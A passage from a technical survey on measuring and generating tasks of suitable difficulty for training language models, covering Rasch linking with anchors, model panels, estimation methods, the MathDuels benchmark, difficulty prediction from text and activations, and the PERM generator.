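|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 40 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 100 × 8 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 400 × 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Using more anchors with fewer rollouts each gives a better estimate of growth, but two rollouts per anchor are too few to spot an individual anchor that behaves oddly.

Pooling the anchors into one pass rate also distorts the estimated gain when they differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them lie two logits below the average and half two logits above. A rise in the pooled pass rate from 0.30 to 0.60 then corresponds to a gain of about 2.6 logits, twice the earlier answer, because much of the learner's growth falls between the two groups, where the pass rate rises slowly with ability. Giving each anchor its own difficulty in the fitted model corrects this.

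A learner eventually passes nearly all of its anchors, which then provide little information about further growth. The designer has to add harder ones while the learner still sometimes fails the old ones, so that the two sets overlap. Each link between sets adds error. If ten successive links each have an independent error of 0.11 logits, the comparison across all of them has an error of about 0.35 logits, so it is better to use fewer, longer links.

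Models that answer several sets of tasks can also link those sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) puts separately calibrated subsets of benchmark questions on one scale by using the models that answered all of them, and notes that human examinees can rarely all answer every question. A training loop can go further by reusing old checkpoints, whose ability stays fixed. If last month's checkpoint attempts this month's tasks alongside the current learner, the difference between their logits shows how much the learner's ability has changed, provided that the old checkpoint still passes some of the tasks.

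In the Rasch model, linking two sets of estimates means adding a single constant to one of them. The two-parameter model also needs a multiplying factor to stretch or shrink the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports such stretching between two versions of METR's time horizon, which expresses a system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Across the seven systems measured on both versions, the fitted slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so adding a constant does not convert one version into the other. The paper recommends choosing shared systems or tasks that span the old score range and several model families.

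Individual anchors can shift a little without spoiling the link. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that when a link is fitted to all the anchors together, their difficulty needs to stay stable only in aggregate. Its method gives more weight to anchors with more responses, and repeats the link for many plausible values of the item parameters so that later estimates reflect the link's uncertainty.

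### Discrimination requires several abilities

Anchors fix the position of the scale. They do not show how steeply success on a new task rises with ability, and no number of rollouts from one checkpoint can show that either. Under the two-parameter model, a checkpoint's pass rate on a task gives one equation,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta - b),$$

with two unknowns, $a$ and $b$, even when $\theta$ is known. A checkpoint of ability 0 that passes 30% of the time may be facing a task with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.85$, or one with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.42$. A thousand further rollouts would pin down the 30% and leave both possibilities open.

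A second model of ability 1 separates them, because it should pass the first task 54% of the time and the second 76%. The discrimination is the difference between the two models' logits divided by the difference between their abilities:

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{logit} p_2 - \operatorname{logit} p_1}{\theta_2 - \theta_1}.$$

The panel therefore needs a spread of abilities. For a task with $a = 1$, two models one logit apart and 40 rollouts from each, the standard error of $a$ is about 0.46. Moving the models two logits apart reduces it to 0.25. (This assumes that the abilities are known exactly and lie on either side of the task's difficulty.)

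Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, also point out that repeated queries of a fixed model reduce the noise in its responses but do not add independent respondents. In their simulations with 100 tasks, the error of the item parameters fell with the inverse square root of the number of models once there were at least 100 models, so halving the error took four times as many models.

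Few training projects can assemble panels of that size. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. Even 192 models may be too few without priors, which pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split a panel of 192 models into random halves, chose the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked them in the other. On two benchmarks, these items kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination, partly because an item can by chance divide a small panel perfectly, with every stronger model passing and every weaker one failing, which makes the best-fitting discrimination infinite. When they added priors, the retained share rose to 68% and 76%.

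The Rasch model is the better choice for a small panel, and it usually measures ability almost as well as the two-parameter model. Bulut fitted both models to 166 runs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The two-parameter model fitted the data better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. The Rasch model is less suitable for a designer who wants to choose tasks by their discrimination, because it doesn't estimate discrimination for each task.

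### Checkpoints or unrelated models

Saved checkpoints of the learner are the easiest panel members to obtain. They share its format and habits, and together they show how it develops during training, so difficulties estimated from their responses should suit the next checkpoint well. But they also share its weaknesses. If every checkpoint fails a certain kind of geometry problem, the problem will be rated very hard even if most other models solve it easily.

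Related models also supply less independent evidence than their number suggests. Suppose that ten checkpoints find the same tasks unexpectedly hard, so that their departures from the Rasch prediction correlate at 0.5. For estimating difficulty, they are then worth only $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.5)$, or 1.8, independent models. (The correlation is an illustrative value.)

Unrelated models bring a wider range of abilities and a measure of difficulty that outsiders can also use. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) used existing response records from 5,000 models for two of its benchmarks and 3,811 for a third. The questions in those benchmarks were public and fixed, whereas newly generated tasks have no such records.

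Large collections also contain families of related models. Takayama and Shimizu analysed more than 6,500 model entries on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In high-school government and politics, models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and one band consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral. The study also shows why all panel members should be tested under the same conditions. It combined records of the probability a model gave to the right option with records of whether its answer was right. For 22 models with both, ability estimates tended to be higher when based on the right-or-wrong records, largely because choosing the likeliest option earns full credit even when the model is unsure. Mixing one model's single most likely answer with another's sampled rollouts would create a similar gap.

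*A Psychology-Based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (Meng, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) collects responses from several different pretrained language models. In earlier work, two of the same researchers had used neural networks trained on different parts of a dataset, with some labels deliberately corrupted to spread the networks' abilities. The 2024 method uses pretrained models instead for greater diversity. Both methods calibrate the difficulty of existing training examples.

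The nearest precedent for newly written tasks comes from evaluation. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) used a panel of nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model attempted each task 40 times, and a task became an anchor if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated Rasch difficulties for the anchors and then held those values fixed. A search program then wrote tasks that a target model passed about half the time, and the panel's responses were used to place the new tasks on the same scale.

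They tested the anchors by removing one panel model at a time and refitting the difficulties. In the category for following instructions with added constraints, difficulties typically moved by 0.12 logits, but one in twenty moved by more than 0.52. Estimated abilities moved by at most 0.05. A panel of nine seems adequate for estimating a model's ability but much less reliable for estimating the difficulty of a single task. Across their four categories, the typical shifts in difficulty were 2.5 to 3.6 times what the fitted Rasch model predicted from chance, so the relative difficulty of tasks really did vary between models.

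They also estimated the new tasks' difficulties without the target model's own responses. This matters because the search keeps tasks that the target passed on about half its attempts, and some tasks reach that rate by chance. The stronger targets still had the harder tasks, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.97 across the categories, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 when they included the target's responses.

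The scale was less reliable for models stronger than those in the panel. One outside model, Falcon-H1R-7B, scored 1.38 on the instruction-following anchors, above the strongest panel member at 0.96. After the search added 49 usable tasks near Falcon's level, its estimate rose to 1.76. The reported standard error was about 0.03, but the calculation assumed that the task difficulties were known exactly. A learner in training will become stronger than its old checkpoints, so the panel needs at least one model stronger than the learner.

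None of these studies compares a panel of checkpoints with a panel of unrelated models on the same tasks. To do so, a designer can estimate difficulties from each panel separately and check which estimates better predict the next checkpoint's pass rates. R-Zero's data weakly suggest that the two sets of estimates would differ, since its later questions were harder mainly for the trained learners and less so for the base model.

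### When a sparse table is connected enough

Not every model needs to attempt every task. But if the models and tasks split into two groups, and no model has attempted a task from the other group, the data do not determine how one group's scale relates to the other's.

Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, worked out how few lines suffice when chance decides who attempts what. With $r$ test takers, a similar number of tasks and a probability $q$ of each attempt, the threshold is about

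$$q = \frac{\ln r}{r}.$$

If tasks are assigned to models at random and the share of the response table that is filled falls below a threshold, the table almost certainly splits into parts with no responses linking them, typically because some model or task has no responses. For 1,000 models and 1,000 tasks, the threshold is 0.7%, or about seven tasks per model. Peng and colleagues prove that when the share is above a constant multiple of this threshold, the estimates exist and approach the true values as the table grows. The proof requires the numbers of models and tasks to grow together and the abilities and difficulties to stay within a fixed range. A panel of ten models facing 10,000 tasks is far outside these conditions, so its designer should plan which tasks the models share instead of assigning them at random.

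A planned design can greatly reduce the number of responses needed. *Judging Plans and Facets*, a guide to Rasch designs, shows a full plan of 1,152 essay ratings and a reduced plan of 180 that still connects every examinee, judge and essay question but gives less precise estimates. In a training loop, anchor tasks that every model attempts connect the response table immediately.

Even when shared items connect all the responses, the data may not determine how far apart two groups are in ability. Linacre describes a table in which two able people and two less able people all answer the same four items. The able pair pass both easy items and have mixed results on the hard ones, while the less able pair fail both hard items and have mixed results on the easy ones. The able pair are plainly better, but the data fit any sufficiently large gap between the pairs. Linacre had analysed a set of Olympic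 skating scores for ten years before noticing such a split in it, although the fit took more than 700 iterations instead of the usual 20 or so. A training loop produces the same pattern when the new checkpoint passes every old task and the old checkpoint fails every new one. The tasks that link two checkpoints must therefore include some that the weaker one passes and some that the stronger one fails.

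Modern software may return plausible estimates even when the data don't support them. Bulut tried to estimate how much of coding agents' ability comes from the language model and how much from the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts. On the full leaderboard, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and for most runs the split between model and scaffold came from the prior, not the data. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds were crossed, the scaffolds' share was 14%.

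It also matters which cells are left empty. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) treats linking as a missing-data problem, and its guarantees assume that responses are missing completely at random. A loop that sends hard tasks only to strong models breaks that assumption, which is a reason to choose the new tasks for the panel at random.

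### Joint, marginal and variational estimation

Joint maximum likelihood finds the combination of abilities and difficulties that makes the observed responses most probable. It is simple and fast, but it exaggerates differences when there are few models and one attempt per task. Suppose two models attempt thousands of tasks once each, and the tasks that only the first model solves are three times as common as those that only the second solves. Under the Rasch model, the true ability gap is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 logits, but joint estimation gives 2.20. The error arises because each task adds an unknown difficulty but only two responses. It shrinks with more models or more rollouts per task. With nine models and 40 rollouts, Wang and colleagues found that joint and marginal estimation ranked the tasks almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.991, though stretching the scale would not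 change a rank correlation.

Joint estimation gives no finite difficulty for a task that everyone passes, because lowering the estimate always improves the fit. If everyone fails a task, the fit keeps improving as the estimate rises, so there is no finite value either. The analyst has to drop such tasks or penalize extreme difficulties.

Marginal maximum likelihood assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually normal, and averages over it instead of estimating each ability jointly with the difficulties. This suits human tests, where many people answer a limited set of items. It does not remove the bias just described, which arises because a few models' responses must determine many separate difficulties. Removing that bias requires averaging over the difficulties as well, which makes the result depend on their assumed distribution. The assumed ability distribution gives a model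 that passes every task a finite ability estimate, but a task that every model passes has no finite difficulty estimate unless the difficulties also have a prior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal estimation with priors on the item parameters and removed tasks with uniform results before fitting. Bulut treated difficulties as draws from a normal distribution and could therefore include the 27 problems that no agent solved in the Rasch fit, but dropped them from the two-parameter fit.

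Variational estimation puts priors on both abilities and difficulties, then approximates the resulting probabilities with a simpler distribution. In Meng and colleagues' version, each ability and difficulty gets its own normal curve, whose mean and width the program adjusts. This scales to very large tables, and Cui and colleagues used it for their thousands of models. Tasks that were always solved or never solved automatically get finite difficulties, but how extreme those difficulties are depends largely on the prior. Treating the parameters as independent also tends to understate the uncertainty.

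For a small panel with several rollouts per task, a penalised joint fit is a reasonable start, and a fit that averages over the difficulties is a useful check. Variational estimation is worth using when the table has millions of cells. With any of these methods, ten passes out of ten show that a task is easy for the panel, but the penalty or prior determines the exact difficulty estimate.

### A working design: MathDuels

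*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin et al., 2026) combines most of these elements, using tasks that the models wrote themselves. It is a benchmark, so no model trained on the problems. Nineteen models from nine providers each wrote 30 mathematics problems across six areas and attempted the problems written by all the others.

A model first wrote a prompt for a hard problem in a given area, then followed that prompt to produce a problem and an answer, and finally revised the problem to require deeper reasoning. In a separate test with four of the strongest authors, solvers got 5.1% of problems wrong when the author wrote them in one step, 9.5% when it used its own prompt, and 25.0% when it also revised them.

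Models did not attempt the problems they wrote. A model supplies the answer that counts as correct for its own problems, so attempting them would be a poor test of its ability. This exclusion makes raw scores unfair, because the model that wrote the hardest problems never attempts them, but a Rasch fit accounts for the difference in difficulty.

A program compared each solver's answer with the author's. If any answer differed, a verifier model, GPT-5.4, was given the problem, the author's answer, and the solvers' answers and reasoning. The verifier removed the problem if it had no unique, well-defined solution. Otherwise, it chose the correct answer, which could differ from the author's. This step removed 11 of the 570 problems, leaving 559 with 18 responses each, or 10,062 responses in total.

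Xu and colleagues then fitted abilities and difficulties jointly, with a penalty proportional to the square of each difficulty. They fixed the scale by setting one model, Grok-4.1-fast-high, at 1500 and converted logits to chess-style Elo units, at about 174 points per logit. A model's rating as an author was the average difficulty of the problems it wrote. If a model answered its own problem incorrectly, they capped that problem's difficulty at the average for the problems the model had answered correctly.

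Solver ratings ranged from 1264 to 2268, or about 5.8 logits. GPT-5.4-high was the best solver, and Gemini-3.1-Pro-high was second at 2214. Their ratings as problem authors were further apart, with Gemini at 1624 and GPT at 1473. Other models solved only 62.9% of Gemini's problems on average. At least one of the three best older solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems written by these two newest entrants, compared with 8.0% of those written by other models. The middle of the overall ranking was still uncertain. On average, a model could have held any of about five ranks.

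Every solver got the same 39% of the valid problems right. These problems don't help rank the solvers, and their estimated difficulties depend on the strength of the penalty. Author ratings average over these difficulties, so they depend on the penalty too. A training loop that copied the design would have used more than a third of its panel's attempts on problems that were too easy for every member.

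The verification has two weak points. It skips problems on which every solver agrees with the author, so a mistake they all share makes a problem look easy. The verifier was also the contestant with the highest solver rating. To test for bias, Xu and colleagues repeated the verification on 414 problems with Gemini-3.1-Pro. The two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases, and on the right answer for 99.4% of the problems both kept.

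### Choosing the panel, overlap, anchors and rollouts

A designer can build a similar calibration for a training loop in five steps. The numbers are starting points based on the arithmetic above, and no experiment has tested them together.

1. **Panel.** Choose about ten models, half of them checkpoints from different stages of training and half unrelated models from at least three families. Include some that are weaker than the learner and at least one that is stronger. Give them all the same prompt, length limit, sampling settings and answer checker. Fit a Rasch model, and estimate discrimination only with a much larger panel and with priors.

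2. **Anchors.** Set aside 100 to 200 checked tasks, with difficulties spread evenly from a little below the learner's present ability to the highest level it may reach. Keep them out of the training data and the generator's prompts, which also preserves them as evidence for an outside audit. Add harder anchors once the learner passes about 80% of the current ones.

3. **Overlap.** Have every panel member and every new checkpoint attempt all the anchors. From each round's new tasks, send a random sample to the panel and the rest only to the learner. If the generator is itself on the panel, leave out its attempts at its own tasks. Before fitting, check that the table forms one piece and that neighbouring checkpoints share tasks with mixed results.

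4. **Rollouts.** Begin with eight per model and task, and spend any extra computation on more anchors or more varied models before more rollouts. A sample of 300 new tasks with ten models and eight rollouts takes 24,000 attempts, compared with the 80,000 that R-Zero spends on filtering in each round. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.15 across the panel, each task's difficulty has a standard error of about 0.29 logits from rollout noise. That is enough to sort tasks into broad bands.

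5. **Checks.** Simulate responses from the fitted model with the same panel and the same gaps in the table, fit them again, and see whether the known difficulties come back. Bulut used such a simulation on artificial leaderboards, following the advice of Jiang and colleagues. Then leave out one panel member at a time. If a task's difficulty moves by more than the width of the band the designer wants to hit, that task needs a more varied panel before its number can guide the generator.

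## Predicting difficulty before any attempt

Calibration takes a lot of compute because every task needs many attempts, and a generator may produce thousands of tasks in each round. With a rough estimate of each task's difficulty, the training loop could run rollouts on the candidates most likely to lie on the frontier. The saving is largest for agentic tasks, such as repairing a large program, where one attempt can take hours.

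A task's text contains some of the information needed to predict its difficulty. A predictor can use simple measures such as length, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text's meaning. It can also use token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are for each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. If other models have already attempted the task, the predictor can use their results too. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes the general method, which is to learn a function from the content of already calibrated questions to their IRT difficulties, then apply it to new questions.

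### How much the text reveals

The broadest test on agents' tasks is in Krsteski and Meyer's *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026). They collected results from 497 agents, each a language model combined with a scaffold, on 5,230 tasks from 17 existing benchmarks in areas including coding, mathematics, web navigation and cybersecurity. The difficulties to predict came from a Rasch model fitted to these results. Krsteski and Meyer standardised them within each benchmark so that a predictor would get no credit for learning that one benchmark is harder than another.

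To compute entropy, they first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about the task. A smaller open model then read the task and the reasoning. At each position it gave every possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, and the entropy there was

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v),$$

which is zero when the model is certain and grows as more continuations become plausible. The full predictor used five such models, along with embeddings, structural features and information about the benchmark. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and fitted difficulty, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation.

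| Features | Other tasks from the benchmark in training | Benchmark unseen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

In a second analysis with the same features, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on known benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones. On unseen benchmarks the correlation varied widely, with a standard deviation (0.26) nearly as large as its average (0.28). A generator's next batch probably falls between the known and unseen cases, because it resembles earlier batches but comes from a generator that has since changed.

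Krsteski and Meyer estimate that prediction uses 25 times fewer tokens than running ten attempts per task, assuming 100,000 tokens per attempt. That saving doesn't apply to short mathematics problems. If five models each read a 4,000-token trace, they process 20,000 tokens, as many as ten attempts of 2,000 tokens each, although reading tokens is cheaper than generating them.

### A high AUC without any difficulty information

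Many studies of prediction report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. In a Rasch model the score is ability minus predicted difficulty, $\theta - \hat b$, and so

$$\text{AUC} = P(\theta_s - \hat b_s > \theta_f - \hat b_f),$$

where $s$ marks the success and $f$ the failure. If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, $\hat b$ cancels and leaves $P(\theta_s > \theta_f)$. This is well above one half, because stronger agents produce more of the successes.

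On Krsteski and Meyer's data, using the same difficulty for every task gave an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, so a predictor can reach an AUC of 0.8 without distinguishing between tasks in the same benchmark. The fitted difficulties gave 0.937.

The designer of a training loop can avoid the problem by testing the predictor on attempts from a single checkpoint. The model's ability is then the same for every attempt, so predicting the same difficulty for every task scores exactly 0.5. Pooling attempts from early and late checkpoints inflates the score again. Pooling obviously different kinds of task, such as puzzles with two numbers and puzzles with five, also inflates it, so the designer should check how well the predictor orders tasks within each kind.

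### Tasks that are harder or easier than predicted

Once rollouts are available, the residual, which is observed difficulty minus predicted difficulty, can help identify faulty tasks. A large positive residual means that agents found the task harder than predicted from its description, perhaps because it is impossible or its checker rejects correct answers. A negative residual may mean that the models have seen the task before.

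Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had discussed in an audit. One lacked information the solver needed. Agents solved it 9% of the time, and its residual was 1.46 − 0.05 = +1.41 standard deviations. OpenAI gave the other as an example of contamination. Agents solved it 72% of the time, and its residual was −0.51 − 0.05 = −0.56 standard deviations.

Both signs are as expected, but the predicted difficulty was 0.05 in both cases, so the observed difficulties alone would have separated the tasks just as well. A predictor with a correlation of 0.4 also leaves most of the variation in difficulty unexplained, and many large residuals will come from sound tasks. Large residuals are useful for deciding which tasks to inspect first, but not for rejecting tasks automatically.

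### Borrowing another model's results

Another model's attempts are more informative than the text. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, used them to choose training problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a fixed pool of 250 competition problems. Before training, a smaller outside model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answered each problem 16 times and a program checked the answers. The share of correct answers, $\hat\varphi$, set the starting estimate of the learner's pass rate, in the form of a Beta distribution with parameters

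$$\alpha = 4\hat\varphi + 0.001, \qquad \beta = 4(1-\hat\varphi) + 0.001.$$

These act as counts of past successes and failures. The 16 answers count as only about four observations because they come from a different model.

At each step the system picks the eight problems with the highest expected chance of a mixed group. It computes this chance by averaging $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$ over the Beta distribution. A problem that the outside model solved 8 times out of 16 scores 0.89, and one that it never solved scores about 0.001. A problem about which nothing is known, so that every pass rate is equally likely, scores 0.78. This is lower than 0.89, even though both problems have an average pass rate of one half, because the learner is more likely to always or never solve a problem whose pass rate is unknown.

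Sha and colleagues compared this method with a version that started from an uninformed estimate, running each sixteen times. The outside answers reduced the share of uniform groups in the first ten steps from 23.8% to 10.6%. Final accuracy on a standard mathematics test differed by 0.7 points, well within the variation expected by chance. When they combined the method with DAPO's filtering in three runs, training used 10.6% fewer rollouts and reached the same average accuracy.

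They also tried a starting estimate from a two-parameter IRT model fitted to a bank of responses from several models. The table compares the starting estimates with reference pass rates from 32 samples per problem. The last column covers only the problems worth finding, the 76 with more than an 80% chance of a mixed group.

| Source of the starting estimate | Rank correlation, all 250 problems | Rank correlation, 76 useful problems |
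|---|---|---|
| One outside model's answers | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| IRT bank | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Length of a small model's reasoning | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The bank's advantage comes largely from ordering problems that are far too easy or far too hard, which a selector would skip anyway. Across three runs with each method, 12.5% of groups in the first ten steps were uniform with the bank, compared with 13.8% with the single outside model. One cheap model may therefore be enough for a first selection, although a panel gives a better scale.

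The learner's results soon outweigh the starting estimate. Each time the system uses a problem, it adds the learner's eight results to the counts, so after one use they have twice the weight of the outside model's results. The method's advantage over the version without outside answers narrowed by about step 40, and over all 60 steps it produced slightly more wasted rollouts, 968 against 885. Part of the reason may be that the counts keep results from earlier checkpoints, so a problem the learner has since mastered can still look useful. With 1,200 problems and 200 steps, the method wasted 17% fewer rollouts overall, though the results of individual runs overlapped.

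A wrong starting estimate can also rank a useful problem too low. Of the 76 useful problems, 21 began near the bottom of the ranking because the outside model had solved them every time or not at all. Of the 19 problems in the pool that the outside model always solved, 13 were useful. The outside model was smaller than the learner, but it had been tuned to follow instructions and the learner had not. A task isn't necessarily too easy for the learner just because a smaller model always solves it.

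The method is less efficient for self-generated tasks. Sha and colleagues collected 4,000 outside answers to save about 875 of the learner's rollouts per run with DAPO. If an outside answer takes as much compute as a rollout, the savings exceed the compute spent after five runs, or sooner if the smaller model's answers take less. They could reuse the answers because the pool was fixed, whereas a loop that writes new tasks every round has to collect new answers each time. Sixteen outside answers per task is also more than the ten attempts by the learner that R-Zero uses for filtering. The method suits a loop whose outside model needs much less compute than its learner, or one that already collects panel responses for calibration.

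### Language models as judges of difficulty

Asking a language model how hard a task looks takes much less computation. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 21 models questions with their correct answers and had them rate the difficulty. The questions came from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with difficulty for real students, ranging from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. GPT-5's correlation rose to 0.47 when its ratings were averaged over several prompts, some of which told it to imagine a weak, average or strong student.

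Stronger models tend to underestimate difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5% of them correctly. GPT-4.1 was the best of the large models, with a weighted kappa of 0.578 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on about a thousand labelled questions, reached 0.625.

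A generator's labels for its own questions may be even less accurate. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, had two models write easy, medium and hard questions for data science lectures. Across 311 questions and 7,888 student answers, the labels had a correlation of 0.06 with actual difficulty. Questions labelled harder were longer and more often contained numbers. About 70% of the questions were so easy that every student got them right. This would have hidden much of any real relationship between labels and difficulty, but it also means that the models often failed to write hard questions when asked to.

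Training language models on real responses helps them predict difficulty. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the answers of students at twenty ability levels, using 754,000 responses to 275 school reading questions. On questions left out of training, the 14-billion-parameter model's estimates had a correlation of 0.503 with difficulty and 0.446 with discrimination. The correlations were 0.239 and 0.061 for a smaller text model trained to predict the same values directly.

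Without such training, models are almost no use for judging discrimination. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models with four prompts each on 793 reading questions. Among questions for students at the same level, the median correlation between the models' judgments and measured discrimination was 0.012, and the highest among the 168 combinations of model and prompt was 0.172. Estimates computed from the models' own answers to the questions had a correlation of 0.231. This signal came from differences between models. When the answers came from a single model given four prompts, three of which asked it to imitate students of different proficiency, the average correlation was −0.006.

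### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Most of these tests compare predictions with difficulty for human students, but a training loop needs difficulty for the model being trained, and the two are only loosely related. When Li and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the 21 models' answers, the resulting difficulties had rank correlations of only 0.13 to 0.39 with the human ones. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students.

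The order of difficulty can also differ between people and models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on French trivia. On the topics that models found hardest, people did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance at every level. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. A human rating such as "competition level" is therefore a poor substitute for a learner's pass rate.

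Models' difficulty ratings are also weak predictors of which questions the models themselves get wrong. Li and colleagues checked whether each model had rated the questions it got wrong as harder than those it got right. The average AUC was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest at 0.67. The inflation described earlier does not affect these figures, because each model's AUC is computed only from its own attempts.

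A model's internal activations may contain more information about difficulty than its stated ratings. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes, which predict difficulty from a weighted sum of activations, on 60 models. The best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty on competition mathematics, but only 0.58 with difficulty derived from models' results on school word problems. The two sets of problems differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the source of the labels alone. While they trained one small model with GRPO, the probe for human difficulty improved and the probe for model-derived difficulty got worse. They regard human labels as the more stable signal, but fixed labels don't reflect which tasks the learner has since mastered.

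*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a model's activations, before it starts to answer, to predict whether it will succeed. This is closer to what a self-generated training loop needs. For GPT-OSS-20B with long reasoning, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.64 and a nonlinear probe reached 0.76.

### When a prediction is enough

A weak prediction is useful for removing tasks that are far too easy or too hard, but it can't place a task precisely. Suppose candidates' difficulties are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two logits, and predictions correlate with them at 0.4. If the average candidate matches the learner's ability, 55% of candidates lie within 1.5 logits of that ability, and choosing those predicted to match it raises the share only to 59%. If the learner is two logits above the average candidate, only 36% lie in that range, and choosing the 10% with the highest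 predicted difficulty raises the share to about 56%.

A designer can therefore use predictions to decide which candidates to try first. Some rollouts should still go to randomly chosen candidates, to check the predictor on the current batch and to catch good tasks that it ranks too low. A predictor trained on standardised difficulties, like Krsteski and Meyer's, gives only an order, so the designer also needs rollouts on a sample of tasks to convert its output to logits.

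Predictions can also serve as starting values that are updated with rollouts. In the same illustration, the prediction leaves an uncertainty of about 1.8 logits. If the learner's ability is known, eight rollouts on a task that it solves half the time give an estimate of the task's difficulty with an uncertainty of about 0.7 logits. The prediction should then have only about 13% of the weight in the combined estimate.

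Rollouts are still needed to measure difficulty when the value itself matters, as it does for anchor tasks and for any claim that the learner has improved. Estimating discrimination requires responses from a panel. Rewarding a generator for predicted difficulty alone is risky because it may learn to write longer questions instead of harder ones.

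## Generating tasks at a requested difficulty

Sorting candidates by predicted difficulty still wastes those written at the wrong level. A generator that took a difficulty as input and wrote tasks to match would need fewer candidates. Researchers have built such generators for simulated worlds, where a few numbers define a task, and for text, where the generator has to write the whole task.

### PERM: from ability to environment

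*Transferable Curricula through Difficulty Conditioned Generators* (Tio and Varakantham, 2023) introduced PERM, the Parameterized Environment Response Model. Each simulated world is described by a few settings, $\lambda$, such as gravity and wind strength. PERM treats these settings as the test item and the learner's total reward in one episode, $r$, as the response. Because rewards are continuous, PERM replaces the Rasch model's logistic curve with a normal (Gaussian) curve. When ability $\theta$ equals difficulty $b$, the learner is equally likely to score above or below the average reward.

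PERM has an encoder that infers difficulty and ability from an episode, and decoders that use the inferred difficulty and ability to reconstruct the episode's settings and reward.

1. PERM picks the first settings at random.
2. The learner plays one episode and collects a reward.
3. The encoder takes the settings and the reward and returns a range of plausible abilities, from which PERM draws one value.
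4. PERM sets the next difficulty equal to that ability.
5. A decoder turns the difficulty into new settings, and the learner plays again.

After a fixed number of episodes, PERM and the learner both update. PERM's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln p(r \mid \theta, b)] + \mathbb{E}[\ln p(\lambda \mid b)] - \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(q(\theta \mid b, r, \lambda)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)\big] - D\big(q(b \mid r, \lambda)\,\|\,p(b)\big).$$

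The first term measures how well ability and difficulty reproduce the reward, and the second measures how well difficulty alone reproduces the settings. The last two terms keep the encoder's estimates $q$ close to the priors $p$, where $D$ measures how far apart they are. PERM adds the second term, which lets it generate worlds. Earlier variational IRT models had no way to get from a difficulty back to an item.

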